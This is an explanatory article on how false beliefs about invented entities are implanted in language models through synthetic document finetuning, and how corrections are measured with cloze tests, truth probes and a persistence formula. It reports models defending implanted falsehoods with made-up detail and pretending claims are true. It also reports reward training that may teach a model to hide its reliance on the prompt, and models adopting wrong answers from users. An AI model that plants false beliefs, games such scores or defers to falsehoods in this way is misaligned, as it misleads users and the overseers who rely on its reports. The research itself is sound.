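# Correcting False Beliefs about Fictional Entities in Language Models

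## What is a false belief about a fictional entity, and how does a model come to hold one?

Large language models produce text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. They learn to do this by training on a very large body of writing, from which they pick up grammar, style and many facts, but also false statements. A model may describe the courses of a university that never existed or list the symptoms of a made-up disease, and it may keep doing so after a user objects.

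A fictional entity is a named person, place, institution or thing that does not exist in the real world. Some are known fiction, such as Hogwarts, which appears widely in the text that models learn from. Others are invented entities, made up for a study or a hoax and new to the model. A correction is any input or change to the model meant to make it stop treating a false statement as true. Users can argue with the model, and developers can edit it or train it further. Much of the best evidence on such corrections comes from experiments with false statements about real things, such as oven temperatures and court rulings, and those results may not hold for fictional entities.

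### Belief as behaviour

In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) loosely define a model as believing a fact if it acts in line with that fact across many different situations. By this definition, a model believes in an invented institution, Harrowmere University, if it recommends the university to applicants, includes it when counting the universities in the region, and uses its founding year to infer the likely age of its library. Repeating one sentence about Harrowmere is not enough. The definition does not require the model to have inner experience.

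Some researchers doubt that we should speak of belief even to this extent, and Wang and colleagues grant that the question is unsettled. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, ties belief to behaviour and points out that a language model in the strict sense is only a function from a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) to probabilities for the next token. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, find it plausible that models have degrees of confidence but call the evidence inconclusive. They add that the usual tests might fail to track such states even if they exist. Looking inside the model does not settle the question either, because, as *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues, an internal state can represent something without being a belief.

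Some evidence supports the behavioural sense of belief. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 16 differently worded questions and decisions about each of 500 cases in three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, the deduction game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. For each case, they used some of the answers to infer a single number between 0 and 1, the model's supposed degree of belief, and then used that number to predict the other answers. Because a flexible enough link between the number and the answers could fit any behaviour, they kept the link simple. For a yes-or-no decision, for example, the log-odds of "yes" are a linear function of the log-odds of the belief. The predictions ranked the held-out answers correctly in roughly 80 to 95 percent of comparisons for highly capable models, but were much less accurate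 for weaker ones.

So "belief" is useful for predicting what strong models do, at least in those settings, none of which involved whether a named thing exists. The word may suit the models in the belief-implanting experiments below less well, since models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B are well behind the best systems of 2026. For example, Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law instead of an inverse square law. The model then used the cube law to solve physics problems, but picked out the true law when it had both descriptions side by side. Because it is hard to call this simply belief or disbelief, later work measures belief depth, meaning how far an implanted fact behaves like ordinary knowledge.

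### Three errors that need different corrections

A model can be wrong about Harrowmere University in more than one way, and the word "false" hides the difference.

Suppose a school-leaver asks where to study marine engineering, and the model suggests Harrowmere University and quotes its fees. The model is wrong about the real world, because it believes that a nonexistent university exists. The correction is "Harrowmere University does not exist". Changing the fees or the founding year would not help, because the model would still recommend a university the applicant cannot attend.

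Now suppose that Harrowmere is the setting of a popular novel in which a shipowner's widow founds it in 1874. A reader asks the model who founded Harrowmere in the story, and the model names a bishop. The mistake is about a detail within a known story, and the correction is that the widow founds Harrowmere in the book. Telling the model that Harrowmere does not exist would be true but would not correct the mistake, because the model can accept this and still name the bishop.

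The remaining case arises mostly in laboratories. A research team writes a profile of Harrowmere that gives 1874 as the founding year, then trains a model on documents that give 1921. There is no campus or novel to check against, so 1921 is false only because the team stipulated 1874. A correction has to refer to that stipulation, for example by saying "the founding year was changed, and the original profile gives 1874". Replies are also hard to score in this case, because an ordinary user would consider "I know of no such university" the best possible answer, while a test that counts founding years would mark it wrong or discard it.

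Published experiments include more than one of these errors, often unlabeled. Wang and colleagues implanted a set of false facts, one of which was that a dwarf planet called "MakeMake II" was discovered in 2024. No such body was discovered that year, so a model that accepts the claim makes an error of existence. A correction can't replace the false discovery date with a true one, as it could for most of their other false facts, which concern real people and things.

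### Where a fabrication can sit

The right correction also depends on whether the false statement is stored in the model's weights, in its context, or in pages and memories that it retrieves.

Weights are the numbers inside a model that determine how it turns input text into predictions. Llama 3.3 70B has about 70 billion of them. Training adjusts them a little at a time so that the model gives higher probability to the text it is learning from. If training has encoded the statement "Harrowmere opened in 1921" in the weights, the model gives "1921" a higher probability after many different phrasings of "When did Harrowmere open?", in every user's conversations, although no single weight holds the statement.

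Finetuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of texts. It can adjust all the weights, but that is expensive for large models, so researchers often use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. The weights of a model are arranged in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves each chosen matrix *W* as it is and learns a correction to it, built from two much thinner matrices *A* and *B*, so that the model computes with

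*W* + (α/*r*) · *BA*

where *r*, the rank, sets how thin the two matrices are, and α scales the correction. Wang and colleagues mostly used *r* = 64 and α = 128 for the open models they trained, which doubles the product *BA* before adding it. For a square matrix with 8,192 rows, an adapter of rank 64 has about one million numbers to learn instead of 67 million. The adapter is also a separate object: an experimenter can take it off and get the earlier model back, which nobody can do with a falsehood that the model absorbed in its original training.

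A made-up claim in the text given to a model can affect its answers without changing its weights. This text includes the user's messages, any document the user has pasted in, and the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator writes. Wang and colleagues found that a system prompt worked at least as well as finetuning for fairly plausible false statements about real things, but much worse for wildly implausible ones. The text no longer affects answers after the conversation ends, unless someone has saved it.

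The last location for a false belief is saved text outside the conversation. Many systems search the web or read notes saved from earlier sessions. The retrieved text enters the model's context, but its source persists outside the conversation, as in the hoax about bixonimania, an invented disease. If a web page lists Harrowmere among the region's universities, a user may persuade the model today that the place is imaginary, but a search tomorrow will retrieve the page again. Retraining the model would leave the page online, and what the model had already learned from the page would remain in its weights even if the page were deleted.

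### Implanting a false fact with synthetic documents

To study how a correction works, researchers first need a model with a known false belief. The main method for putting one into the weights is synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which further trains the model on many generated documents, all written as if a chosen statement were true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) built on the procedure of Wang and colleagues. Harrowmere can illustrate the steps, though neither team used it.

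1. Write a universe context. This is a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the statement is true. For Harrowmere it would cover who founded the university and when, what it teaches, and why a reader might not have heard of it. The supporting detail makes the claim more believable and settles questions that a bare sentence would leave open. Wang and colleagues also extract a list of key facts from the description.
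2. Choose document types. A language model proposes kinds of text in which the fact might naturally appear, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and then specific ideas within each kind: an obituary of a Harrowmere professor, say, or a regional history with a page on the university.
3. Generate the documents. The language model writes several texts for each idea, then criticises and revises them to remove inconsistencies and leftover placeholders.
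4. Train. Slocum and colleagues combined 40,000 such documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and finetuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a model already prepared for chat, using LoRA. The model learned to predict the text of the documents, as in its original training.

In the last step, Slocum and colleagues put a short marker in front of each synthetic document, without training the model to produce the marker, and mixed in the web pages. Without these measures, the model brought up the implanted fact too often when answering unrelated questions.

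The documents contain no instruction to defend the claim in conversation. When the model later tells a user about Harrowmere, it draws on the obituaries and local histories it was trained on, much as it draws on its original training for true facts. To test this similarity, Wang and colleagues trained models on equal amounts of either synthetic documents or real news reports about true events from after the models' training data ended. The models learned the new information about equally well from both.

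It is less clear which property of the documents produces the belief. Wang and colleagues first reported that the revision step greatly increased belief. In June 2025 they added that a bug had kept the universe context from the model that wrote the first drafts, and that revision helped less once the bug was fixed. They concluded that consistency matters most, partly because training on rewordings of the universe context worked about as well as training on the full set of documents when the model had to choose between the true and false accounts. Slocum and colleagues, who tested whether the belief carries over to indirectly related tasks, found that variety among the documents was a key factor. Both findings can be right, since recognising a claim is different from using it in other tasks.

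How easily a model adopts a false belief also depends on its prior knowledge. Slocum and colleagues sort their facts into four categories by prior plausibility, and the examples in every category are about real things.

| Category | Example of a false statement | Conflict with earlier knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After the knowledge cutoff (the date at which the training data ends) | Indonesia withdrew its application to the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 | None in the training data |
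| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | Contradicts reports of a recent event, but no basic knowledge |
| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Sounds technical and plausible, fails on inspection |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic science or history |

Across 24 facts, SDF often produced beliefs that behaved much like ordinary knowledge, though it worked least well on the egregious ones. For the after-cutoff facts, the team picked surprising true events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and used false versions in which the event never happened. The model already found many of these false versions likely before SDF training, so a high belief rate (the share of test answers that agree with the false statement) partly reflects its earlier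 guess.

Invented entities don't fit neatly into the scheme. Harrowmere University is close to the after-cutoff category because no training text denies that it exists. But Wang and colleagues, who used a similar scheme without the "subtle" category, classified MakeMake II as an egregious falsehood, along with the cube law of gravity.

### Why researchers invent entities

If a model trained on documents about a real university gives the wrong founding year, the cause is hard to establish. The error might come from the experiment, a mistake on an old web page, or confusion with another university. An invented university does not appear in the model's earlier training data, so researchers can trace the model's later statements about it to the experiment. They also know how many times the model was trained on the claim, which is very difficult to count for a real fact.

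Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, built a dataset on this principle. They wanted to study how models memorise facts and did not test corrections, but a correction experiment could use their dataset because it contains invented claims and documents that present them as ordinary news. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all of it. It first wrote short premises for made-up events, then expanded each into an outline of people, places and other details, which the team calls a fictsheet. It turned each outline into news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts, then wrote questions and answers about these documents. One event involves a "Ring of Silence Protocol", first piloted at Lake Ypsilon.

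The team then had GPT-4o answer every question twice, once with the document and once without. For the multiple-choice tests, they used only questions that GPT-4o could not answer without the document, because a correct answer to a guessable question would not show that a model had learned anything from training.

In their experiments, when the fiction made up 50 or 100 percent of the training text, the models seemed only to memorise the wording. When it made up 5 percent and the rest was ordinary web text, they also got better at multiple-choice questions about the events, although they had trained only on the documents. The outlines taught the least, even though the models had memorised most of them almost perfectly. A bare list of facts about Harrowmere may therefore spread the fabrication less effectively than varied articles would. This agrees with what Slocum and colleagues found for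 SDF with real things.

Realistic fiction was difficult to generate. GPT-4o did not produce enough variety on its own, so the team added unusual words and a year to each prompt. They also steered away from fantasy and science fiction, but still got many duplicate questions and more overlap between events than they wanted. "Western and Eastern" appeared as a multiple-choice option in nearly a third of the questions, whatever the subject. Other questions had two defensible answers, such as "shared suffering" and "shared suffering and humanity", but only one counted as correct.

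The most serious problem for traceability is that a model can guess well about an invented entity even though it has no earlier knowledge of it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on two-thirds of the fictional events and held back the rest. Accuracy rose from 31.9 to 45.3 percent on questions about the trained events, and almost as much, from 30.5 to 43.4 percent, on questions about the events held back. Training on web text alone brought no such improvement, so the fiction was responsible. But the model seems to have learned mostly what GPT-4o's made-up events tend to be like, and only a little about particular ones.

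An experiment on Harrowmere therefore needs a second invented university that the model never trains on. If answers about both improve equally, the training has taught the model little about Harrowmere. The experiment also needs a direct question about whether Harrowmere is real, because a model can choose the right founding year from four options and still treat Harrowmere as fictional.

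## How can one tell whether a false belief has survived a correction?

Suppose a developer trains a model to believe that Harrowmere University exists, then corrects it by training it further on the statement that no such university exists. When a user asks about Harrowmere, the model now replies that it is imaginary. The model may have dropped the belief, or it may have learned only to give that reply and still count Harrowmere's students when someone asks how many people study in the region.

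To separate such cases, Slocum and colleagues measure belief depth by three properties. Generality is whether the model uses a claim in related tasks, robustness is whether the claim survives scrutiny and argument, and internal representation is how closely the model's internal activity on the claim resembles its activity on true statements. They built these tests to find out how firmly they had implanted a false fact, which should ideally show up on every test. The tests can also check a correction, but then a false belief that shows up on even one test is reason to doubt that it was removed.

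### Direct questions

Slocum and colleagues ask a model directly about a fact in three formats, which they took from Wang and colleagues. In the first, the model answers an open question, and a second language model judges whether the answer fits a description of a world where the false claim is true or a description of the real world. The second format is a multiple-choice question with one false and one true option. In the third, the model reads both full descriptions and reasons about which is more likely to be true. Belief rates for egregious falsehoods about real things are much lower in this comparison than on open questions. If a developer used open questions before a correction and the comparison after it, the belief rate could fall even though the correction had done nothing.

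For an invented entity, one of the direct questions should be whether it exists at all. A good version comes from Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, who wanted to know whether training on invented things disturbs a model's sense of what is real. Their entity cloze gives the model a question and the start of an answer, "Is *e* real or fictional? It is", where *e* is the name of the entity. The experimenter then reads the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word and computes

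*p*(*e*) = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

If "real" has probability 0.30 and "fictional" 0.10, then *p*(*e*) is 0.75. Probabilities of 0.003 and 0.001 also give 0.75, but that figure means much less because the model would almost always continue with another word.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, used the cloze to check for side effects. They had trained models to treat any statement in a specially marked part of the prompt as true. For each entity, they averaged *p*(*e*) over three wordings of the question and three system prompts. They paired 24 invented entities with real ones of the same type, such as the mineral orrenite with olivine and the Ondari River with the Irrawaddy. Reality separation is the average for the real entities minus the average for the fictional ones, so 1 is perfect discrimination and 0 is none. An unmodified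 Qwen3-8B, a small open model, averaged 0.946 for the real entities and 0.008 for the invented ones, which gives

0.946 − 0.008 = 0.938

With only 24 pairs, the 95 percent interval is fairly wide, from 0.848 to 0.995. On a second set, which paired known fiction such as Hogwarts with real things such as Eton College, the same model reached 0.992.

The developer needs *p*(Harrowmere) itself to tell whether a correction about Harrowmere worked, because reality separation does not show this. Separation on other entities shows whether the training has changed beliefs that nobody meant to change, and both teams found that SDF can reduce it. Reporting the two averages as well as the difference helps, because separation can fall when the model rates invented things as more likely to be real or real things as less likely to be.

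A model may also show some belief in an entity that was absent from its training data. Before any training on them, Nutter and colleagues' invented target entities had an average *p*(*e*) of 0.25 in Qwen3-14B and 0.385 in Llama 3.3 70B. If a correction brought such an entity back down to 0.25 in the Qwen model, no measurable trace of the implanted belief would remain, even though *p*(*e*) would still be far from zero.

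### Questions that depend on the fact

A model that has only learned to say "Harrowmere is imaginary" may not change its answers to questions that don't mention the name. The generality tests use such questions. For the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, Slocum and colleagues asked for smart oven code, safety protocols for commercial bakery kitchens, and an estimate of what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance. The estimate takes several steps because it depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. For Harrowmere, a developer could ask for a tour of university open days in the region or the number of student beds the region needs.

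A good indirect question doesn't hint at the false belief. One of Sutradhar and Roger's false facts is that New York City is the capital of Canada and is in the Himalayas. They ask roughly how many metres above sea level Canada's capital is. An answer in the thousands reveals the false belief, although the question mentions neither New York nor mountains.

These tests can show that a claim has become connected to a model's other knowledge, but not whether the model believes it or is playing along. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, a system prompt that asserted the false fact also affected how models performed tasks and made estimates, but the prompted models often abandoned the claim when challenged. A task's wording can also suggest the claim, so the researchers instructed their judge to require specific details that the model could not have inferred from the task. Sutradhar and Roger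 apply a stricter rule, counting an answer as belief only if neither the answer nor the reasoning before it cites the prompt as the source. The unmodified Qwen3-8B scores close to zero under this rule because, when it goes along with a false fact in the prompt, it nearly always cites the prompt.

After a correction, the developer should ask the model about the claim directly and also give it problems whose answers depend on the claim, because a model can repeat the correction and still reason from the old claim. Slocum and colleagues saw something close to this with the cube law of gravity. Their model, like Wang and colleagues', rejected the law when asked to inspect it but used it in physics problems. A developer who had only asked the model to spot the falsehood would have thought the belief was gone.

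### Challenges to the answer

Robustness tests challenge the model's belief in the false claim. Slocum and colleagues told the model in a system prompt that someone had just finetuned it on something false and that it should answer from first principles. They also asked it to criticise a text that assumed the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Sutradhar and Roger used a shorter exchange in which the user first doubts the answer and then says that authoritative references state the opposite. They counted the belief as surviving only if the model asserted the claim at the start and again after both objections.

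Such pressure helps to expose pretence. Slocum and colleagues told an unedited model to pretend that a false fact was true. It scored well on open and multiple-choice questions, but poorly once they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. In another test, where the false answer would have caused real harm, the pretending model gave up subtle falsehoods and false accounts of past events much more often than the model trained with SDF. After a correction, a developer could reverse the test by telling the model that someone has recently trained it to deny something true and asking what it actually believes. If the model affirms Harrowmere again, the denial was shallow. An unexposed model should get the same message, since the suggestion alone might make a model affirm the name.

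But a model can also accept a correction out of deference. When Slocum and colleagues simulated a web search that returned a detailed account of the truth, their SDF models' belief rate fell substantially. When they gave an unedited model a search result that supported the falsehood, it adopted the false account to a similar extent for most types of fact. Models follow authoritative text in their context whether or not it is right, so a model that yields to such text may have held its belief firmly beforehand.

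### Readings of internal activity

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, or activations, for every token. A linear truth probe is a simple classifier that works on these numbers. If *h* stands for the activations of one layer at the last token of a statement, the probe computes

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

Researchers fit the weights *w* and the constant *b* on statements they know to be true or false, then apply the probe to statements about the implanted fact. Slocum and colleagues used layer 35 of Llama 3.3 70B and 200 statements that categorized something correctly or incorrectly, such as by calling an airline a company or a plant. They counted an implanted fact as believed only when the probe labelled the false version true and the true version false.

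Both SDF and prompting scored highly on this test, except with the most egregious facts. Since the prompted models often abandoned the same claims in debate, a standard probe alone is not enough to distinguish a deep belief from one that lasts only as long as the prompt. The format of the statements also matters. When the team used chat-style statements instead of multiple choice, the probe indicated a lot of false belief even in the unedited model, perhaps because it does not generalize well to that format.

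Nutter and colleagues applied truth probes to statements that an entity exists. In an unmodified Qwen3-14B, real and invented entities were about 30 percentage points apart on the probe, but 87 points apart on the cloze. After SDF, invented entities scored as more real on the cloze, while the main change on the probe was that real entities scored as less real. A probe reading taken after a correction therefore cannot replace a missing cloze reading from before it.

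Standard probes test whether an implanted falsehood resembles ordinary truths. Adversarial probes are stricter because researchers train them to find any remaining difference between the two. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of these 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. They explain that if the probe correctly classifies implanted falsehoods it was not trained on, the model's activations may still encode what is true, even when its answers do not reflect it.

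The adversarial probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but they could not distinguish the most plausible ones from genuine knowledge. Those were all the false events dated after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five dated before it.

The model may still believe some of the falsehoods that the probes caught, because a probe may detect traces of how a fact got into the model rather than whether the model accepts it. The 20 implanted true facts helped guard against this because they came from the same kind of synthetic documents. When the team left them out, the probes caught more of the false events from before the cutoff. Even with this control, some traces probably remained. The team broke down one adversarial probe with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into simpler features. Some features responded to false statements, as expected, but others responded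 to hypothetical scenarios or to words about what is normal. The synthetic documents used words of surprise much more often than ordinary web pages, so the probe may partly have detected that the documents presented the fact as unexpected. The model could still believe such a fact, just as people can believe a fact they remember being surprised by.

A probe's failure to distinguish a falsehood from a truth does not prove that the model believes the falsehood, because a linear classifier can miss a difference that a more complex one would find. The falsehoods that escaped detection were also about recent events, so it is unclear how such a probe would classify claims about an invented university. A corrected model has also been through two rounds of training, each of which may leave its own traces.

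The Jacobian lens turns activations into words. Normally, the model predicts the next token from only the last layer's activations. For an earlier layer *l*, the lens multiplies the activations *h*ₗ by a matrix *J*ₗ, which approximates how a small change in *h*ₗ would affect the last layer. The model's own output step then converts the product *J*ₗ*h*ₗ into a ranking of tokens. Sutradhar and Roger counted words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" among the top ten tokens, in English and Chinese because Qwen produces both.

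They tested the lens on false statements, mostly about real things. Just after the unmodified Qwen3-8B read a false statement in the marked part of the prompt, the top ten contained an average of 0.534 of these words over layers 16 to 28, against 0.007 after a true statement. Models that each learned one false fact through SDF averaged 0.006 for their own fact and 0.324 for the facts implanted in other models. If a correction really undid such a belief, the number for the model's own fact should rise again.

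The count can be misleading, though. For false statements placed in an ordinary system prompt, without the special marking, it fell from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the models trained to accept marked facts. So training can lower the count even for falsehoods that the model has no special reason to accept. Sutradhar and Roger also compared the count for each fact with how often the model still asserted that fact after two objections. In one trained model, the two were unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.03). In another, facts with a higher count survived less often (−0.37). A test on Harrowmere would also need a different word list, because the English half of the current list has no word for "fictional" or "nonexistent".

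### Calculating persistence

Most of these measures give a number before the correction and another after it. To interpret them, a developer needs two more models for comparison. Let *B* be the belief rate before the correction and *A* the rate after it. *C* is the rate in a copy of the believing model that gets no correction but is otherwise treated the same, and *N* is the rate in a model that never met the false claim. Then

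persistence = (*A* − *N*) / (*B* − *N*)

A persistence of 1 means the whole belief remains, and 0 means the model answers as if it had never encountered the claim. Replacing *A* with *C* gives the persistence without a correction. The difference between the two values, (*C* − *A*) / (*B* − *N*), is the effect of the correction itself.

*N* accounts for guessing and for models' tendency to accept claims about unfamiliar names. *C* accounts for beliefs that would fade without the correction. If the correction is further training, the copy should get the same number of training steps on unrelated text. If it is a message from the user, the copy should get a neutral message of similar length.

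The numbers in this table are an illustration, not the results of an experiment.

| Model | Belief rate | Persistence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the correction (*B*) | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| After the correction (*A*) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Copy given no correction (*C*) | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Never exposed to the claim (*N*) | 0.30 | 0.00 |

Only a fifth of the belief survived, but the correction did little to remove the rest. The false-answer rate fell from 0.80 to 0.40, and the never-exposed model already gives the false answer 30 percent of the time. The belief therefore added 0.50 to the rate, and 0.10 of that is left, which is a persistence of 0.20. In the copy that received no correction, persistence still fell to 0.30, so the correction accounts for just 0.10 of the total drop of 0.80. With only the first two rows, a developer would divide 0.40 by 0.80 and wrongly report that half the belief survived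 and that the correction removed the other half.

The formula is unreliable when *B* is close to *N*, which can happen when the model found the claim likely from the start. If *B* is 0.55 and *N* is 0.50, a change of 0.05 in *A* moves persistence from 0 to 1, so the raw rates should appear next to the result. Persistence can also be negative. For a university that does not exist, a negative value is a good result, because it means the corrected model accepts the university less often than a model that is only guessing.

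### How scoring can mislead

The belief rates in the formula depend on which answers they exclude. Slocum and colleagues discard answers that the judge labels ambiguous. When asked about events after the knowledge cutoff, models also declined to answer about 50 percent of the time before finetuning and about 20 percent after it. The published scores cover only the remaining answers.

Leaving answers out of the score matters more with invented entities, because "I know of no such university" may be among them. Suppose a corrected model gives 100 answers about Harrowmere. Thirty treat it as real, ten say that it does not exist, and sixty say that the model knows nothing about it. Dropping the sixty gives a belief rate of 75 percent (30 out of 40), while keeping them gives 30 percent. The judge's instructions also class an answer as ambiguous if it contains made-up details that match neither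 description. An answer that replaces the implanted founding year of 1921 with an invented 1950 could therefore be left out of the score, even though it still treats Harrowmere as real.

Sutradhar and Roger keep every question in the total, which prevents the inflated 75 percent but counts an evasive answer as no belief. It is safer to report the shares of false, true and unclear answers separately, and how many of the unclear answers still treat the entity as real.

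A score also becomes much less informative once developers train the model to improve it. Sutradhar and Roger did this knowingly in a second stage of training, which used reinforcement learning, a method that makes rewarded responses more likely. They rewarded the model for acting on the false fact without citing the prompt, which is almost their definition of belief. The belief rate went up, but they warn that the model may only have learned to stop mentioning the prompt. Their failed attempts show that a high score can be poor evidence of belief. With one version of the reward, the model acted on the false fact 95 percent of the time, but when it did so in answering direct questions, it still cited the prompt in 78 to 93 percent of those answers. In another run, the model reached a belief rate of 100 percent after its reasoning had shrunk to almost nothing.

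A correction can go wrong in the same way if developers reward a model for denying that Harrowmere exists. The model will probably learn to deny it, and asking more questions of that kind will reveal little about what else has changed. Sutradhar and Roger took their main measurements on types of question they had not used for the reward, and added the Jacobian lens as a check. Developers who train a correction on direct questions could save the estimates, the planning tasks and the internal readings for the final test.

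## Does telling the model that it is wrong change its mind?

Any user can try to correct a model by sending it a message. A school-leaver who cannot find Harrowmere University on any map might write "I don't think this university exists", and the model may well apologise and suggest another university. Whether this changes anything beyond the next reply depends on where the fabrication is stored and what the message contains.

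### A fabrication in the prompt against one in the weights

On ordinary questions, a model with a false fact in its system prompt can behave much like one that learned the fact through SDF. Slocum and colleagues used both methods to implant the same 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, to compare how the models respond when challenged. To give prompting a fair chance, they had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 system prompts for each fact, each as convincing as possible, and kept the one that worked best when the model had to choose between the true and the false account.

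The warning about false finetuning lowered the belief rate of the SDF models only slightly, but that of the prompted models substantially. When the SDF models criticised a text that assumed the false fact, they usually missed the falsehood, except with the least plausible facts. In the four-turn debates, Claude 4 Sonnet pointed out contradictions in the claim. Prompted models often conceded, but SDF models mostly did not, and they often tried to persuade Claude with supporting details from the made-up world in which the claim was true. A model that had learned about Harrowmere through SDF might answer a sceptical user with an invented founder's name and an invented list of degree courses.

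The difference probably arises because a prompt leaves the model's earlier knowledge in place. The weights of a prompted model still favour baking cakes at 350°F, and only the text of the prompt supports 450°F. A challenge adds text against that claim and leads the model to rely on its earlier knowledge, which is correct. After SDF, the weights themselves favour 450°F, so a model that reasons again from first principles draws on altered knowledge.

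Measurements of models' internal activity partly support this explanation. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play characters whose beliefs differ from the modern consensus, such as Aristotle on the motion of the sun. Prompting changed what the models said but hardly changed the readings of truth probes. By contrast, Slocum and colleagues' standard probe classed most falsehoods given in a prompt as true. The results may differ because playing a character is not the same as accepting a text presented as fact.

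Training a model on a claim does not always make the model believe it. Sturgeon and colleagues found that supervised finetuning, which trains a model on example answers, also had little effect on the truth probes. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which the system prompt labelled a set of claims as false and told the model to pretend they were true. When they removed that prompt, the model stopped asserting the claims, because it had learned to pretend they were true without believing them.

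Most of the 24 facts concern real things, so the results may not carry over to Harrowmere. A model prompted with a falsehood about cakes can return to the correct temperature when challenged, but an ordinary model's weights contain no fact about Harrowmere to return to. A prompted fabrication might therefore last longer. However, the unmodified Qwen3-8B rated invented entities as almost certainly fictional in Sutradhar and Roger's cloze test, so a sceptical user would be pushing such a model towards its default answer. Experiments on real things can't show which effect is stronger.

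### Longer reasoning

A challenge might also fail because the model answers too quickly. Slocum and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-32B, which can write out its reasoning before answering. They implanted six false facts: two egregious, two subtle and two about events before the knowledge cutoff. Then they lengthened the model's reasoning in four ways. They asked for up to 30 steps of thought, asked for more rigorous analysis, told the model to think for anywhere from five seconds to a full working day, or forced it to use an exact number of tokens. In every version, they also told it to consider how reliable its knowledge was and whether the claim contradicted its other knowledge.

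None of the four methods consistently lowered the belief rate. The tests stopped at about 1,200 tokens because beyond that the model only repeated itself. It switched between the true and false accounts partway through in 10 percent of cases or fewer, and with the more plausible facts it typically switched from the true account to the false one. In one answer about cakes, the model mentioned 350°F, acknowledged that this was common advice, and still settled on 450°F.

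Reasoning helps when a model can check a claim against something it knows independently. Here, training had altered the knowledge closest to the claim, and the model tended to build on whichever account it started with. Slocum and colleagues suggest that models get little practice at questioning deeply held beliefs because reasoning training doesn't reward it. That training could change, and 1,200 tokens of reasoning is not much by 2026 standards. But in models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones held the implanted beliefs at least as strongly as the smaller ones.

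### Why models rarely take an answer back

Even without an implanted belief, models seldom withdraw a wrong answer. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) studied cases in which the model had the knowledge to do so. For example, a model asked for a politician born in New York City may name Hillary Clinton, although it gives a different birthplace when asked directly where she was born. Yang and Jia collected such answers from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, had each model continue writing straight after its answer, and counted how often it took the answer back.

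Telling a model that it was wrong led it to retract its answer in only 1.5 to 26 percent of cases, depending on the model and the type of question. Of the answers the models retracted, 77 to 99 percent were in fact wrong.

Yang and Jia tested whether a model that gives a wrong answer detects the error while answering. They trained a truth probe on unrelated trivia and science questions and applied it at the end of each answer. The probe's reading was a weak predictor of whether the answer was correct, but a much better predictor of whether the model would retract it. This reading, which they call the model's momentary belief, can therefore differ from what the model says when asked about the fact separately.

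They then changed the momentary belief directly. For each layer *l*, they took the average activations after correct answers and subtracted the average after incorrect ones, which gives a direction *v*ₗ. At the last token of a new answer, they shifted the model's activations *h*ₗ along it:

*h*ₗ′ = *h*ₗ ± α*v*ₗ

Here α sets the size of the shift. The models retracted more than 70 percent of their answers with the minus sign, which shifts them towards "incorrect", and almost none with the plus sign, which shifts them towards "correct". Part of the effect came from what the models wrote next, because a model shifted towards "correct" tended to stop after the name, while one shifted towards "incorrect" went on to add details such as the birthplace, which could reveal the mistake. The 70 percent includes correct answers, so the shift made the models retract more often but did not make them better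 at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

These experiments are about real people, and no user objected in them, but they suggest that an objection works only if it changes how the model processes the claim when it answers. Asking where Hillary Clinton was born could do that, because the model's stored fact is correct. A model trained to believe in Harrowmere would probably get the checking questions wrong too, for example by naming a town when asked where the university is.

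### Naming the truth

A user can correct a model by saying only that something is wrong or by saying what is true. To separate the two, Tran (2026, *Not One Belief*) asked Qwen2.5-7B 200 trivia questions about real things and then varied only the user's second message. The model's first answers were right on 119 questions and wrong on 81.

| User's second message | Wrong answers put right (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) |
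| --- | --- | --- |
| Asks for the answer again | 0 | 5 |
| Says the answer is wrong and offers no other | 12 | 71 |
| Says the answer is wrong and names the right one | 65 | 15 |
| Names the right answer without objecting | 57 | 10 |
| Names a wrong answer without objecting | 1 | 77 |

Telling the model only that it was wrong did far more harm than good. Naming the right answer repaired most of the errors, and it worked nearly as well when the user never said that the model was wrong. When the user both objected and named the right answer, at least 80 percent of the 15 recorded losses were artefacts of the automatic answer matching. Starting a new chat repaired none of the 81 errors, and asking repeatedly repaired only two by the fifth turn, whereas stating the right answer at the third turn repaired 75 to 95 percent, depending on how it was stated.

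In the last row of the table, the model gave up 77 of its 119 correct answers when the user simply stated a wrong one. It largely adopted whatever answer the user supplied, so accepting a correction is not proof of good judgement. A user who is mistaken about Harrowmere could introduce a falsehood as easily as another user could remove it.

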